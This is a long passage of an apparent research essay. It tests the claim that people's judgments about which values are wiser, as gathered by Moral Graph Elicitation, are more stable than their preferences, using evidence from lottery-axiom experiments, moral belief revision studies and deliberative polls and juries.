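Simple arithmetic shows how much stability a comparison can lose. Suppose that people's ratings of two values each have a retest correlation of 0.7, about what the studies of adults found. Suppose also that people who rate one of the values highly tend to rate the other highly, with a correlation of 0.5 that stays the same from one round to the next. If the ratings vary equally, the retest correlation of the difference between them is:

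(0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

This figure falls as the two values have more in common, because the difference between their ratings then reflects less of what people think and more of the noise in both ratings. Moral Graph Elicitation pairs values that have a lot in common, since one is supposed to be a wiser version of the other. Stable ratings of values are therefore weak evidence that verdicts between them are stable. But the calculation assumes that people reach a verdict by checking which value appeals to them more. Someone who has seen how curiosity corrects a problem with discipline has a reason to give the same verdict next time, even if discipline appeals to her more that day.

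## Which gives way when a principle and a choice conflict

A parent might judge curiosity a wiser guide than discipline and still prefer a chatbot's advice to lock away the games console until the homework is done. If a researcher showed her the conflict, she could change her preference, her judgment, both, or neither. If judgments about wisdom are more stable than preferences, she will usually keep the judgment. No study found so far has tested this with values, but economists have run similar tests with rules for choosing between lotteries. They ask people which rules they want to follow, have them make choices, show them where their choices conflict with those rules, and see whether they revise the rules or the choices.

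These experiments are the closest match to the claim found so far, though a loose one. A rule about lotteries, like a judgment about which values are wiser, is a general judgment about how to choose. But the rule only requires a person's choices to be consistent with each other, and almost no one values it for its own sake.

### From endorsement to revision

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested six such rules, which economists call axioms, on 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. One rule, transitivity, requires anyone who chooses lottery A over B and B over C to choose A over C.

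Participants first saw each rule as a picture, with coloured circles standing for lotteries they had not yet seen. For transitivity, they decided whether to have the rule determine their choice between A and C or to make it themselves. Their pay could depend on the result, so endorsing a rule they disagreed with might cost them money. Eighty-three percent accepted transitivity, and the average for the six rules was about 85 percent. Participants also saw the opposite of each rule, such as one that would give them C over A in the same situation. They accepted these only about 10 percent of the time, so they weren't just agreeing with everything.

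Participants then made 33 choices between actual lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck took the problems from earlier studies in which people had often broken the rules. Of those who had endorsed transitivity, 43 percent broke it at least once, for example by choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

In the last stage, each participant saw the rule she had endorsed and the choices that broke it on one screen. She could change any of the choices, withdraw the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. Of these conflicts, 41 involved transitivity. Participants resolved 27 by changing their lottery choices and 2 by withdrawing the rule. They changed nothing in 7, and the other 5 ended in other ways, such as new choices that still broke the rule.

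Participants changed their choices in 47 percent of the 468 conflicts across all six rules, gave up the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. When participants had endorsed the opposite of a rule and then broken that opposite, they gave it up more often (35 percent) than they changed their choices (20 percent).

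A person can resolve a cycle of three choices by reversing any one of them or by withdrawing the rule. Someone who picked one of these four changes at random would change a choice 75 percent of the time, so the baseline should be 75 percent rather than 50. The actual figure for transitivity, 27 out of 29 (93 percent), is still well above that.

Endorsing a rule also did little to make people follow it. Participants broke rules they had endorsed 30 percent of the time and rules they had not endorsed 24 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If values work the same way, a parent's judgment about curiosity might override her preferences whenever someone points out a conflict but have little effect on them otherwise.

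Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people that tested one of the harder rules, independence. Under this rule, if you prefer lottery A to lottery B, you should still prefer A after someone mixes the same third lottery into both. Participants who had endorsed independence and then broken it changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of conflicts. The rate was the same for participants who had endorsed the opposite rule and then broken that. So people may change their choices to fit a rule because it is on the screen, whether or not it is a good rule. Participants with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the independence rule, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

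### Simple rules and complicated ones

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) suspected that the average for the six rules hid large differences between the rules. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, they reanalysed the original data rule by rule, accounting for the dependence between each person's answers. They confirmed that people prefer the standard rules to their opposites. But people changed their choices to fit the standard rule significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second rule, a person who would pick fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta should also pick fish when the pasta has run out.

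Arithmetic partly explains the transitivity result. Reversing any one choice in a cycle of three restores transitivity, but if the three choices are transitive, only one of the three possible reversals creates a cycle. A person who changed choices at random would therefore appear to favour transitivity. The irrelevant alternatives principle doesn't have this problem, so it gives the fairer comparison.

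Bayle and colleagues also chose this rule for a new online experiment with 451 Americans. The effect reappeared but was much smaller. On average, participants corrected 21 percent of their violations of the standard rule by changing their choices, against 7 percent for its opposite, compared with 71 and 17 percent in the original laboratory data. The online participants kept most of the choices that conflicted with the rule.

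Participants were also less discriminating in what they endorsed. Seventy-eight percent endorsed the standard rule and 51 percent endorsed its opposite, so at least 29 percent endorsed both. This is a problem for anyone who collects judgments about values online, because some people will agree to a general statement without working out what it commits them to.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity explains why some rules influence people more than others. Three of the four rules that showed no clear effect involve mixing lotteries together, and people may not see how their choices break such a rule even after an explanation. The fourth, consistency, is the simplest of all, since it only requires choosing the same way when the same choice comes up again. In the original data, participants resolved 79 percent of their conflicts with it by changing their choices. But so few had endorsed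 the opposite rule that there were only 7 conflicts with it for comparison, so the lack of a clear effect may just reflect too little data.

Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people who keep violating independence are rejecting it. This fits poorly with the point about complexity, because someone who cannot see the conflict has not rejected the principle. Researchers who confront people with their values would need to check that those people understand the conflict before counting an unchanged answer as considered.

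### When people have a reason to break the rule

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that the original experiment made the rules look too good, partly because it gave people no hint of why they might want to break them. For their own experiment, they picked lotteries in which a person could have such a reason. Three of them test transitivity:

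| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Lottery B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Lottery C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

One draw determines the column for all three lotteries, so people can see what they would have won with a different choice. Someone choosing between A and B may pick B because she would hate to get €5 when she could have had €14. Between B and C, she may pick C to avoid getting €3 instead of €9. Between C and A, she may pick A to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. Her choices form a circle, though she had the same reason for each. When Loomes and colleagues offered 100 people these lotteries in 1991, with payoffs half as large and in pounds, 21 of them chose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

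Herweg and colleagues made several other changes. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the standard ones look good by comparison, and called each rule a "choice assistant". People reviewed all their choices related to a rule together, including those that fitted it, so they could see if they had broken it repeatedly. The researchers also counted people who had never endorsed the rule. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and following the rule, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it.

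Fewer people endorsed the rules this time, 61 percent on average. The main analysis covered 237 people and four rules, or 948 pairs of a person and a rule. In 240 of these pairs, the person broke the rule and her final answers fitted the definition of either an intentional violation (about 70 percent) or a mistake (about 30 percent).

Much of this apparent reversal of the original result comes from whom the researchers counted. Someone who rejected transitivity at the start and then broke it has no conflict between principle and choice. Including such people helps show whether people accept the rule, which is what Herweg and colleagues wanted to know, but testing which side gives way requires looking at people who had endorsed it. Among them, the share of intentional violations was about 30 points lower, falling from 73 to 43 percent for transitivity.

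In the original experiment, the nearest equivalent figure is 7 percent, because people gave up transitivity in 2 of the 29 conflicts they resolved. So the choice of whom to count accounts for a little under half of the gap between 7 and 73 percent. How the lotteries appeared on screen seems to matter little for transitivity, because Herweg and colleagues got a similar result when they showed another 112 people the lotteries in the original format. They did not separately test the new lotteries, the milder wording, the missing opposites or the joint review, so these could each explain part of the remaining gap.

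Even among people who had endorsed the rules, the result depended on the rule. Dominance says to choose one lottery over another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some. When their choices conflicted with dominance, people changed the choices significantly more often than they gave up the rule. For the other three rules, including transitivity, neither response was significantly more common.

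### Arguments for both sides

The dispute about independence is much older. The economist Maurice Allais thought it reasonable to choose the safer lottery when it guarantees a prize and the riskier one when neither does, although this can break the rule. The statistician Leonard Savage made such choices when Allais put them to him, but on reflection he decided he had made an error and changed them. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They showed participants an argument against their choices and let them choose again, and violations remained common. But the study had only 29 participants, and no money was at stake.

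Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 people and real payments in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024). Each participant chose between a safer and a riskier lottery in two problems. In each problem, 75 of the 100 tickets paid the same amount whichever lottery she chose, so independence requires ignoring those tickets and choosing the same way both times. She then read an argument against her choices and chose again.

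Of the 60 people who had broken the rule, 32 now followed it. Of the 87 who had followed it, 31 switched to the pattern Allais defended. About 41 percent broke the rule both before and after the arguments. Before the arguments, people broke it in either direction about equally often, but afterwards 50 of the 61 violations were the kind Allais defended. Humphrey and Kruse know of no argument for the opposite pattern, and most people who had chosen it gave it up.

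The results suggest that people tend to revise choices they can't defend and keep many of those they can. The results fit less well with Taylor's idea of a change that only goes one way, since each argument persuaded many people. However, each participant read only one argument, and some may have gone along with it because they had just read it. Voters in the moral graph trial likewise read a story in favour of one move but none in favour of the reverse.

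### How long corrected choices last

None of these experiments asked people weeks later whether they stood by their corrections. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, came closer. They had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same choice in different ways, for example as two chance events in a row or as a single one with the combined odds. When a student's answers differed, the researchers asked whether the difference made sense and let the student revise either answer, both or neither. They did not ask students in advance which rules they wanted to follow, so the study examines how stable preferences are after people confront an inconsistency, but does not test those preferences against a general judgment.

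The 237 students who came back two to four weeks later made their answers match in 46 percent of the conflicts. They changed only 1.9 percent of the already matching pairs they were shown, so the invitation to revise was not enough to make them change their answers. They usually said they revised because they had made a mistake (46 percent) or because answering the questions had changed what they wanted (38 percent). By their own account, most of these revisions were reasoned, if the changes lasted.

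Many of the conflicts came back. The average number of choice cycles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session but was 0.8 at the start of the second. The students had not learned to avoid cycles for good, but most faced different sums of money the second time, so they hadn't necessarily reversed any particular correction.

Reflection made the students' preferences a little more stable. Benjamin and colleagues also compared answers across the two sessions, and found that first answers agreed 68.1 percent of the time and final answers 72.2 percent. Among students who faced the same sums both times, agreement rose from 72.5 percent for first answers to 77.7 percent for final answers.

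In Moral Graph Elicitation, people reflect before they vote, whereas raters in RLHF usually just pick a reply. If judgments about which values are wiser turned out to be more stable than preferences, the extra reflection could explain the whole difference. To test the claim fairly, researchers should give people the same chance to reconsider their preferences.

### A moral principle meets a counterexample

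Moral principles are closer to values than rules about lotteries are, and they may give way when they conflict with a choice. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied the principle that people should take "whatever means necessary" to save as many lives as they can. Most people strongly agree with it, yet nearly everyone thinks it wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others.

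In the first experiment, 195 people judged a series of short stories. The last story was about the surgeon for one group and had nothing to do with morality for the other. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on a sliding scale, and 67 of them rated it again about six hours later. Both times, the people who had read about the surgeon agreed with the principle less than the others did.

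A second experiment, in which 117 people completed both parts, found the same. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had not read about the surgeon would rate the principle higher about 82 percent of the time right after the stories and 80 percent six hours later. Among participants who rated the principle only after the delay, the figure was 67 percent, so the story affected even people who had not been asked about the principle right after reading.

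So people revised the principle, and the revision lasted at least six hours, though nobody knows whether it would have lasted a week. Horne and colleagues inferred the revision from the difference between the two groups, because they had not asked people about the principle beforehand. Their design also gave people little reason to keep the principle and change their judgment of the surgeon instead. They never showed participants the conflict or invited them to reconsider that judgment, and they chose a case on which almost everyone agrees. In a case that divided people, participants might have kept the principle and changed their judgment of the case.

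People may not have changed their minds about the principle. As Horne and colleagues acknowledge, some may not have thought of killing an innocent person when they first read "whatever means necessary", and the story could have shown them what the words covered. The philosophers Lerner and Leslie (2013) describe a similar problem with general statements. People often agree that all ducks lay eggs, although male ducks don't. Someone may agree in the same loose way that curiosity is wiser than discipline, and mention the exceptions she has in mind only if a case brings them up.

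Other evidence that conflicts change moral views is thin. The philosophers Kumar and Campbell say there is plenty, but *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* objects that they cite only three papers, all about the order in which people judge cases. People's reports of change may not settle the matter either. In *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?*, participants who considered a moral belief as a decision in a difficult situation reported more change in their attitudes than those who saw it as a bare claim, but the two groups' moral judgments were similar.

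### From lottery rules to values

These experiments suggest that a principle is most likely to govern choices when people can easily see what it requires and have no good reason to depart from it. Whether people follow dominance depends heavily on the situation. In the main analysis by Herweg and colleagues, the lotteries gave people a reason to break the rule, and about half of them did so at least once. In the original format, which listed the payoffs in order, the better lottery was easy to spot and the reason was hidden, and nobody broke the rule. Independence meets neither condition, and almost everyone accepts a counterexample to the principle about saving lives.

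Some verdicts about values may be as easy to follow as dominance was in that format. For example, helping a user think critically about the viewpoints on a decision is wiser than just listing them, and few people would have a reason to insist on the list. The verdict that growth is a wiser guide than adherence for answering the Christian girl is more like independence. A devout participant may keep wanting the chatbot to advise against the abortion because of the consequences of not adhering to one's beliefs. If she then took back her verdict, she would have a reason for the change, but her first-order preference would still have outlasted her judgment about which value is wiser.

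People can also deny that a choice conflicts with their values, whereas someone who has chosen A over B, B over C and C over A can't deny that her choices violate transitivity. The devout participant, for example, could say that helping the girl grow in her faith requires advising against the abortion. She would then keep both the verdict and the preference. Horne and colleagues expect this response to be especially likely when people have stated their convictions publicly. A researcher who recorded only whether the verdict survived would count it as stable, even if its meaning had changed.

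In a direct test of the claim, researchers could also show each participant a verdict she had given and a reply she had preferred, and ask whether she thought the two conflicted. If she did, she could change either answer, both or neither. Some participants should also see pairs that already agreed, to measure how often people revise an answer just because someone asks. Others should see a verdict that an earlier group had rejected, paired with a reply that conflicts with it, to measure how readily people go along with any general statement. A month later, all participants would answer the original questions again without seeing their corrections. If the verdicts had changed the preferences only while both were on the screen, the old preferences should have returned.

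## What changes when people deliberate

In the lottery experiments, people reconsidered their answers alone, and most learned nothing new except that their own choices conflicted. Deliberation adds other people's information and arguments, which can change what participants believe about the facts, what they want done, or which values they care about. If judgments about which values are wiser are more stable than preferences, discussion should change them less, or the changes should last longer.

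No study found so far has used a comparison group and measured both preferences and judgments about wisdom before a discussion, just after it and months later.

### A weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin devised Deliberative Polling, the best-known form of organised deliberation. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then give participants briefing materials with arguments for and against each policy option. The participants spend a weekend together, alternating between small groups and larger sessions where they question experts who disagree. Moderators keep anyone from dominating the small groups and don't push for consensus. At the end, everyone answers the original questions again.

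In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States met to deliberate at a hotel in Dallas, in an event called America in One Room. In groups of about 13, they discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed them for more than a year, along with 844 people who answered the same surveys but did not attend.

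Before the weekend, 26 of the proposals sharply divided Republicans from Democrats. The parties' average ratings moved significantly closer on 20 of these. Some shifts reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The comparison group hardly changed over the same period.

Fishkin and colleagues combined each person's ratings of the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' averages, from *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, show how much of the movement remained the following July:

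| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

After ten months, participants had kept about 29 percent of their shift on immigration and 16 percent on foreign policy. They had kept nearly all of their shift on health care, but that shift had been small. Across all the proposals, about a third of the shift remained. When Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for changes in the comparison group, this remaining shift also seemed to disappear.

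These are averages of first-order preferences, so they don't show how many individuals returned to their earlier answers, or why. Some participants may have gone along with their group in Dallas and returned to their real opinions at home. Others may have forgotten the arguments that persuaded them, or heard new ones during a bitter election campaign. Only the first explanation clearly implies that the change in Dallas wasn't reasoned.

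Fishkin and colleagues don't think the reversal undermines Deliberative Polling as a form of consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the issues are fresh and they have heard the competing arguments. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't require the kind of stability claimed for judgments about wisdom. An informed discussion may not produce answers that people will still give next year.

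A year later, the groups still differed widely in how they intended to vote. In October 2020, 60 percent of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31 percent for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. In the comparison group, the gap was only 4 points. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, and ten months after the event they were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, which they must have learned after the weekend, since this knowledge had not increased by the end of it.

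A voting intention is a first-order preference, so deliberation seems to have had a lasting effect on one preference while its effect on the policy views that might support that preference faded. This is a reason not to assume that choices are always less durable than the more general opinions behind them.

Dropout can't explain much of the return to earlier policy views, since 491 of the 523 participants answered those questions again in July. The gap in voting is harder to be sure about because it depends on how similar the two groups were. The groups had similar demographics and party loyalties in every survey, and before the event they were equally willing to grant that their opponents had good reasons. But people who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may differ from others in ways the surveys didn't measure.

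Another worry is that slanted briefing materials could push people towards the organisers' views. In this case, an advisory committee with differing opinions checked the materials for balance, and participants moved left on immigration but right on the economy. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation can move people in either direction depending on the issues. The choice of proposals therefore matters even when the arguments are balanced. For a later event on reforming American democracy, Fishkin's team had a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists compile the list of proposals, according to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*. If a group discussed values, its conclusions would similarly depend partly on who chose the cards.

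### Agreeing on what an issue is about

After a discussion, people can agree on what the issue is about even if they still disagree about what to do. For example, participants who disagree about what ChatGPT should tell the Christian girl might come to agree that the main question is how far it should steer her. This agreement would be closer to a judgment about values than a policy opinion is, and it might be easier to reach than agreement on what ChatGPT should tell her.

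List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, looked for this kind of agreement in nine Deliberative Polls where participants ranked options on thirteen issues in total. They inferred this agreement from a pattern in the rankings called single-peakedness, rather than by asking participants what they thought each issue was about.

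Suppose an electricity company can build coal, gas or wind power. Coal is the cheapest and dirtiest, wind is the cleanest and most expensive, and gas is in between. People who see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness can place the options on a line in the order coal, gas, wind. A person's ranking is single-peaked on this line if she likes options less the further they are from her favourite in either direction.

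| Ranking, best to worst | Single-peaked on the line coal–gas–wind? |
|---|---|
| Coal, gas, wind | Yes |
| Gas, coal, wind | Yes |
| Gas, wind, coal | Yes |
| Wind, gas, coal | Yes |
| Coal, wind, gas | No |
| Wind, coal, gas | No |

The last two rankings put the middle option at the bottom. Someone who likes coal best and gas least is probably not thinking mainly about cost and cleanliness. People who rank the options coal, gas, wind want the opposite of people who rank them wind, gas, coal, but both groups may well see the issue in the same way. If everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line, majority votes can't form a cycle like the one Klingefjord and colleagues found in the moral graph.

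For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most people. On average, the best-fitting line fitted 51 percent of people before deliberation and 61 percent afterwards. The largest increase, from 52 to 80 percent, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. The options on that issue ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing.

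The increase depended on how much attention an issue had already received. It averaged 14 percentage points on the seven issues that the public had barely discussed and 12 points on three moderately prominent ones. There was no average increase on the three most prominent issues (the British monarchy, an Australian referendum on becoming a republic, and New Haven's airport). Questions such as whether exploring options is a wiser guide than listing viewpoints are also unfamiliar to the public, so discussion might well help people see them in the same terms. This evidence gives less reason to expect such an effect for abortion.

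Participants who did well on a test of relevant facts at the end also showed a larger increase than those who did badly, 15 points compared with 5. List and colleagues take this as a sign that learning was at least partly responsible. But some of those who knew most at the end had also known most at the start, so it is unclear how much they learned over the weekend.

Group pressure explains these results poorly. If people had given in to the majority, more of them should have ended up with the same first choice, but agreement on first choices fell for nine of the thirteen issues. People may instead have copied the rankings of politicians they trust, which would produce the same pattern without any shared understanding. List and colleagues accept this possibility but think the results for well-informed participants count against it.

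The analysis did not use a comparison group, but the New Haven poll included a useful substitute. Half the participants discussed the airport before tax sharing, and the other half did the reverse. In each half, the increase on tax sharing came largely or entirely while people were discussing it. This makes it unlikely that the briefing materials or the passage of time caused most of the increase.

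These results show that deliberation can create a common view of an issue, but not that the view is stable. The line that fitted the most people changed during the weekend on eight of the thirteen issues. The option that would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote also changed on eight. On this crude count, people's shared view of an issue was no more stable than their collective preference. List and colleagues report no later survey, so the new lines may have faded as the policy views from Dallas did.

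### Goals and policies in the same polls

Three of these polls come closer to testing the claim because the same people ranked both policies and broader goals. The electricity companies SWEPCO, CPL and WTU commissioned them in Texas. The policies were ways to meet demand for electricity, such as conservation or new wind and solar plants. The goals included keeping costs down, protecting the environment and meeting everyone's basic needs.

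Ranking these goals resembles judging which values are wiser, because in both cases people compare criteria for making a choice in a stated context. But a goal can be more important without being wiser in the sense Klingefjord and colleagues intend. Some of the goals, such as being able to increase production quickly, are also only means to other ends.

List and colleagues did not compare how far the two kinds of ranking moved, but their published counts of first choices allow a rough comparison. In the SWEPCO poll, for example, wind and solar fell from 69 to 29 percent of first choices among policies. The table shows the net share of first choices that moved from one option to another, in percentage points.

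| Poll | Movement among policies | Movement among goals | Did the majority's top policy change? | Did its top goal change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEPCO, 232 people | 40 points | 32 points | Yes | Yes |
| CPL, 216 people | 54 points | 28 points | Yes | Yes |
| WTU, 230 people | 37 points | 23 points | No | Yes |

First choices among goals moved less than first choices among policies in all three polls, which supports the claim. But the majority's top goal changed in every poll, while its top policy changed in only two. Judged only by which option won, the goals were slightly less stable.

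Participants' views on policies may also have changed more than their views on goals mainly because the policies were less familiar. Before the weekend, about a third of participants gave no single first choice among the policies, compared with fewer than 5 percent among the goals. By the end, nearly everyone had a first choice on both, so some of the change on policies came from people forming a preference for the first time.

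We also can't calculate from these net figures what share of individuals switched. The polls had no later survey to check whether the new ranking of goals outlasted the new ranking of policies. Still, of the studies found so far, these polls come closest to measuring how deliberation affects both preferences and comparisons between values in the same people.

### A jury on a rainforest road

In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people spends several days on one issue, and researchers can examine each member's reasoning in detail. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) analysed a jury of twelve people who met for four days in 2000 to consider the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through rainforest in the far northeast of Australia. Before and after deliberating, each member ranked five options, from making it an ordinary surfaced road to closing it, and sorted 42 statements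 about the road by how much they agreed with each.

Eleven of the twelve members changed their first choice. The number who ranked closing the road first rose from two to seven, and the number who ranked it last fell from seven to zero.

Jurors' factual beliefs also changed. At the start, they tended to agree that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs, but their average agreement fell from 1.4 to −0.8 on a scale from −4 to 4. They also came to doubt that the road was important for quick access to remote areas, partly because an inland route already existed. Their environmental concern shifted from the reefs to the development that the road might bring to the rainforest.

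Niemeyer and Dryzek conclude that the jurors' basic commitments, to the environment and to fair access for local communities, did not change substantially. This appears to support the claim, since their values stayed stable while their preferences changed along with the facts. Niemeyer (2011), in *The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation*, similarly argues that deliberation at two such events corrected distortions caused by manipulation or by a focus on emotive symbols. On this view, the alarming claim about the reefs had kept people from working out which policy suited their values.

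However, the evidence about values is much less precise than the evidence about preferences. Each juror gave an exact ranking of the options, but the conclusion about values rests on how the researchers interpreted the sorted statements, the discussions and the exit interviews. Niemeyer and Dryzek also point out that almost everyone accepts basic values such as these. People differ mainly over which values should have priority and how they apply to a case, and judgments about which values are wiser concern those differences.

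The jury's priorities did change. Before deliberating, many members thought that any gain for the environment would be a loss for the community. Afterwards, they were more inclined to think that both could benefit. If asked which value was the wiser guide to the road's future, a member might have picked one at the start and rejected the question at the end. That would be a change in judgment, though probably a reasoned one.

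The jurors may have influenced one another for bad reasons as well as good ones. The average correlation between two jurors' rankings of the options rose from 0.13 to 0.72, while the correlation between their sorted statements rose only from 0.45 to 0.52. They converged far more on what to do than on why, which could be a sign of conformity. But by the end, pairs of jurors who sorted the statements alike also tended to rank the options alike (a correlation of 0.75), which had not been true before. If jurors had merely gone along with the group, their rankings should not have followed their reasons so closely. With only twelve people, no comparison group and no later survey, the case can only suggest an explanation.

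### What divers and anglers would pay

Kenter, Jobstvogt and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of information, value-deliberation and group-based decision-making on values*, measured values with a questionnaire, which allows a more direct comparison. They distinguish "transcendental" values, the principles and life goals people hold across situations, from "contextual" values, which concern a particular case. They measured contextual values by asking British divers and sea anglers how much they would donate to protect hypothetical marine sites. Willingness to pay is close to a first-order preference.

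Participants first completed an online survey. A few months later, they attended a four-hour workshop, where they discussed information about marine life and then gave new figures. They then told one another stories about places in the sea that mattered to them, marked the five values most important to them on a long list, and discussed those values. After this, they gave figures again. In each part of the workshop, they also discussed what donation would be fair to ask of divers and anglers in general.

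| Stage | Average personal donation | Average "fair" donation |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey | £8.86 | not asked |
| After discussing information | £9.22 | £5.72 |
| After discussing values | £7.28 | £4.30 |

Information alone barely changed the average personal donation, but after the discussion of values it was 18 percent lower than in the survey. The fair donation was lower still, but it was a response to a different question, so the fall from £8.86 to £4.30 does not measure how far individuals changed their minds.

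The participants' transcendental values also changed. On a scale from −1 to 8, the average rating for egoistic values, such as wealth and authority, fell from 2.86 to 2.25. The average for altruistic values, such as equality, fell from 4.85 to 4.46. Biospheric values, such as respect for the earth, did not change significantly, so they became more important relative to the others. If participants had compared the values instead of rating each separately, some of their judgments might also have changed.

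We can't tell from these figures whether the values or the donations changed more. Egoistic values fell by 7 percent of the length of the scale, which looks small beside an 18 percent drop in donations. That fall is also 21 percent of the starting average, which looks large, but this percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. A fair comparison would divide each change by the amount that people's answers normally vary without any discussion, but the study had no comparison group to measure this. Participants also valued different sites before and after they discussed values.

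The results may not apply to divers and anglers in general, let alone other people. Of 1,683 people in the survey, only 95 also took part in a workshop. The analysis of donations excluded 43 of those 95 because they had objected to the payment questions or given strategic answers at some stage. Objections that the money should come from elsewhere rose from 15 percent in the survey to 26 percent in the first part of the workshop. Kenter and colleagues suggest that a few vocal objectors may have encouraged others. The storytelling could also have steered people, since the organisers asked them to consider whether their favourite places made them feel connected to nature. That may be partly why biospheric values held up while the others fell.

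In the survey, people with stronger altruistic and biospheric values tended to offer more money. This link disappeared after the discussion of information and returned after the discussion of values. Evidently, a value can last through an afternoon but influence choices only when something brings it to mind. Similarly, in the lottery experiments, people who endorsed a rule often ignored it until researchers showed them that their choices conflicted with it.

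Participants felt more confident about their workshop answers than about their survey answers, and most thought that decision-makers should use values from workshops. Their confidence is a reason to take deliberation seriously as a form of public input, as are moral graph participants' reports that the interview clarified their thinking. But Kenter and colleagues did not question the workshop participants again later, so nobody knows whether their workshop answers lasted longer than their survey answers.

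### Deliberations about AI, and about wisdom

Deliberations about how AI should behave would be more relevant than those about roads and fish. A limited search found none from 2025 or 2026 with published answers from the same participants before the discussion, just after it and months later, but one may exist. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* instead investigates whether online discussions with an AI-assisted moderator can have some of the same effects as in-person Deliberative Polls. If they can, recruiting the large samples needed for a direct test of the claim should become cheaper.

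The search also found no deliberation, on any subject, where organisers asked people before and after which of two values was wiser to act on. A Deliberative Poll could include such questions by adding pairs of value cards for some of the issues. Participants already answer the same questionnaire twice, and most of those in the Dallas study answered it again ten months later. If they had also judged which values were wiser guides to immigration policy, researchers could have checked whether any shift in those judgments lasted better than the shift in their policy views.

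## Whether wording, stories and persuasion can move wisdom judgments

Voters in the moral graph trial read only one side of each comparison, a story GPT-4 wrote to make the move from one value to another look like a gain, whereas participants in a Deliberative Poll read arguments for and against each proposal. Klingefjord and colleagues describe no check in which participants also read a story about the opposite move, and they say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story sways people. If voters would have accepted a move in either direction, the arrows in the graph depend largely on which story GPT-4 wrote.

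Klingefjord and colleagues also see an advantage in the stories, because voters learn the reasoning behind a move before they judge it, much as people in a deliberation hear one another's reasons. This is a fair point, since a story can change someone's mind by giving her a good reason. A useful test therefore has to separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the storytelling.

### The same story told backwards

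In the trial's story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator used to stick to routines and follow role models but often felt "exhausted and uninspired". Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of eager research that required no discipline, and the narrator concluded that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to achieve things. The story describes the drawbacks of discipline and the benefits of curiosity, but doesn't mention any drawbacks of curiosity.

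GPT-4 could easily write the opposite story by following its usual steps with the two cards swapped. For example, a narrator who follows every new interest takes up astronomy, then drops it when the mathematics gets hard. A friend who plays the violin explains that she practises every morning, whether she feels like it or not. The narrator starts studying for an hour each evening, can find the planets by spring, and concludes that discipline turns an interest into an achievement.

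Suppose the same participants read both stories, and 80 percent say the first narrator became wiser while 60 percent say the second did. At least 40 percent must have endorsed both moves, because the two figures add up to 140 percent. At most 60 percent can have endorsed both, because only 60 percent endorsed the second.

| What participants endorsed | If the overlap is smallest | If the overlap is largest |
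|---|---|---|
| Both moves | 40% | 60% |
| Only the move to curiosity | 40% | 20% |
| Only the move to discipline | 20% | 0% |
| Neither move | 0% | 20% |

The trial's format would have recorded 80 percent support for an arrow from discipline to curiosity. Adding the second story shows that only 20 to 40 percent of participants favoured that direction over the reverse.

People may have good reason to endorse both moves. The first narrator lacked curiosity and the second lacked discipline, so each may have learned something. But under Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person who has learned to choose by the wiser value no longer needs the other one. Someone who endorses both moves probably thinks that people need both values, so her votes shouldn't count towards an arrow in either direction.

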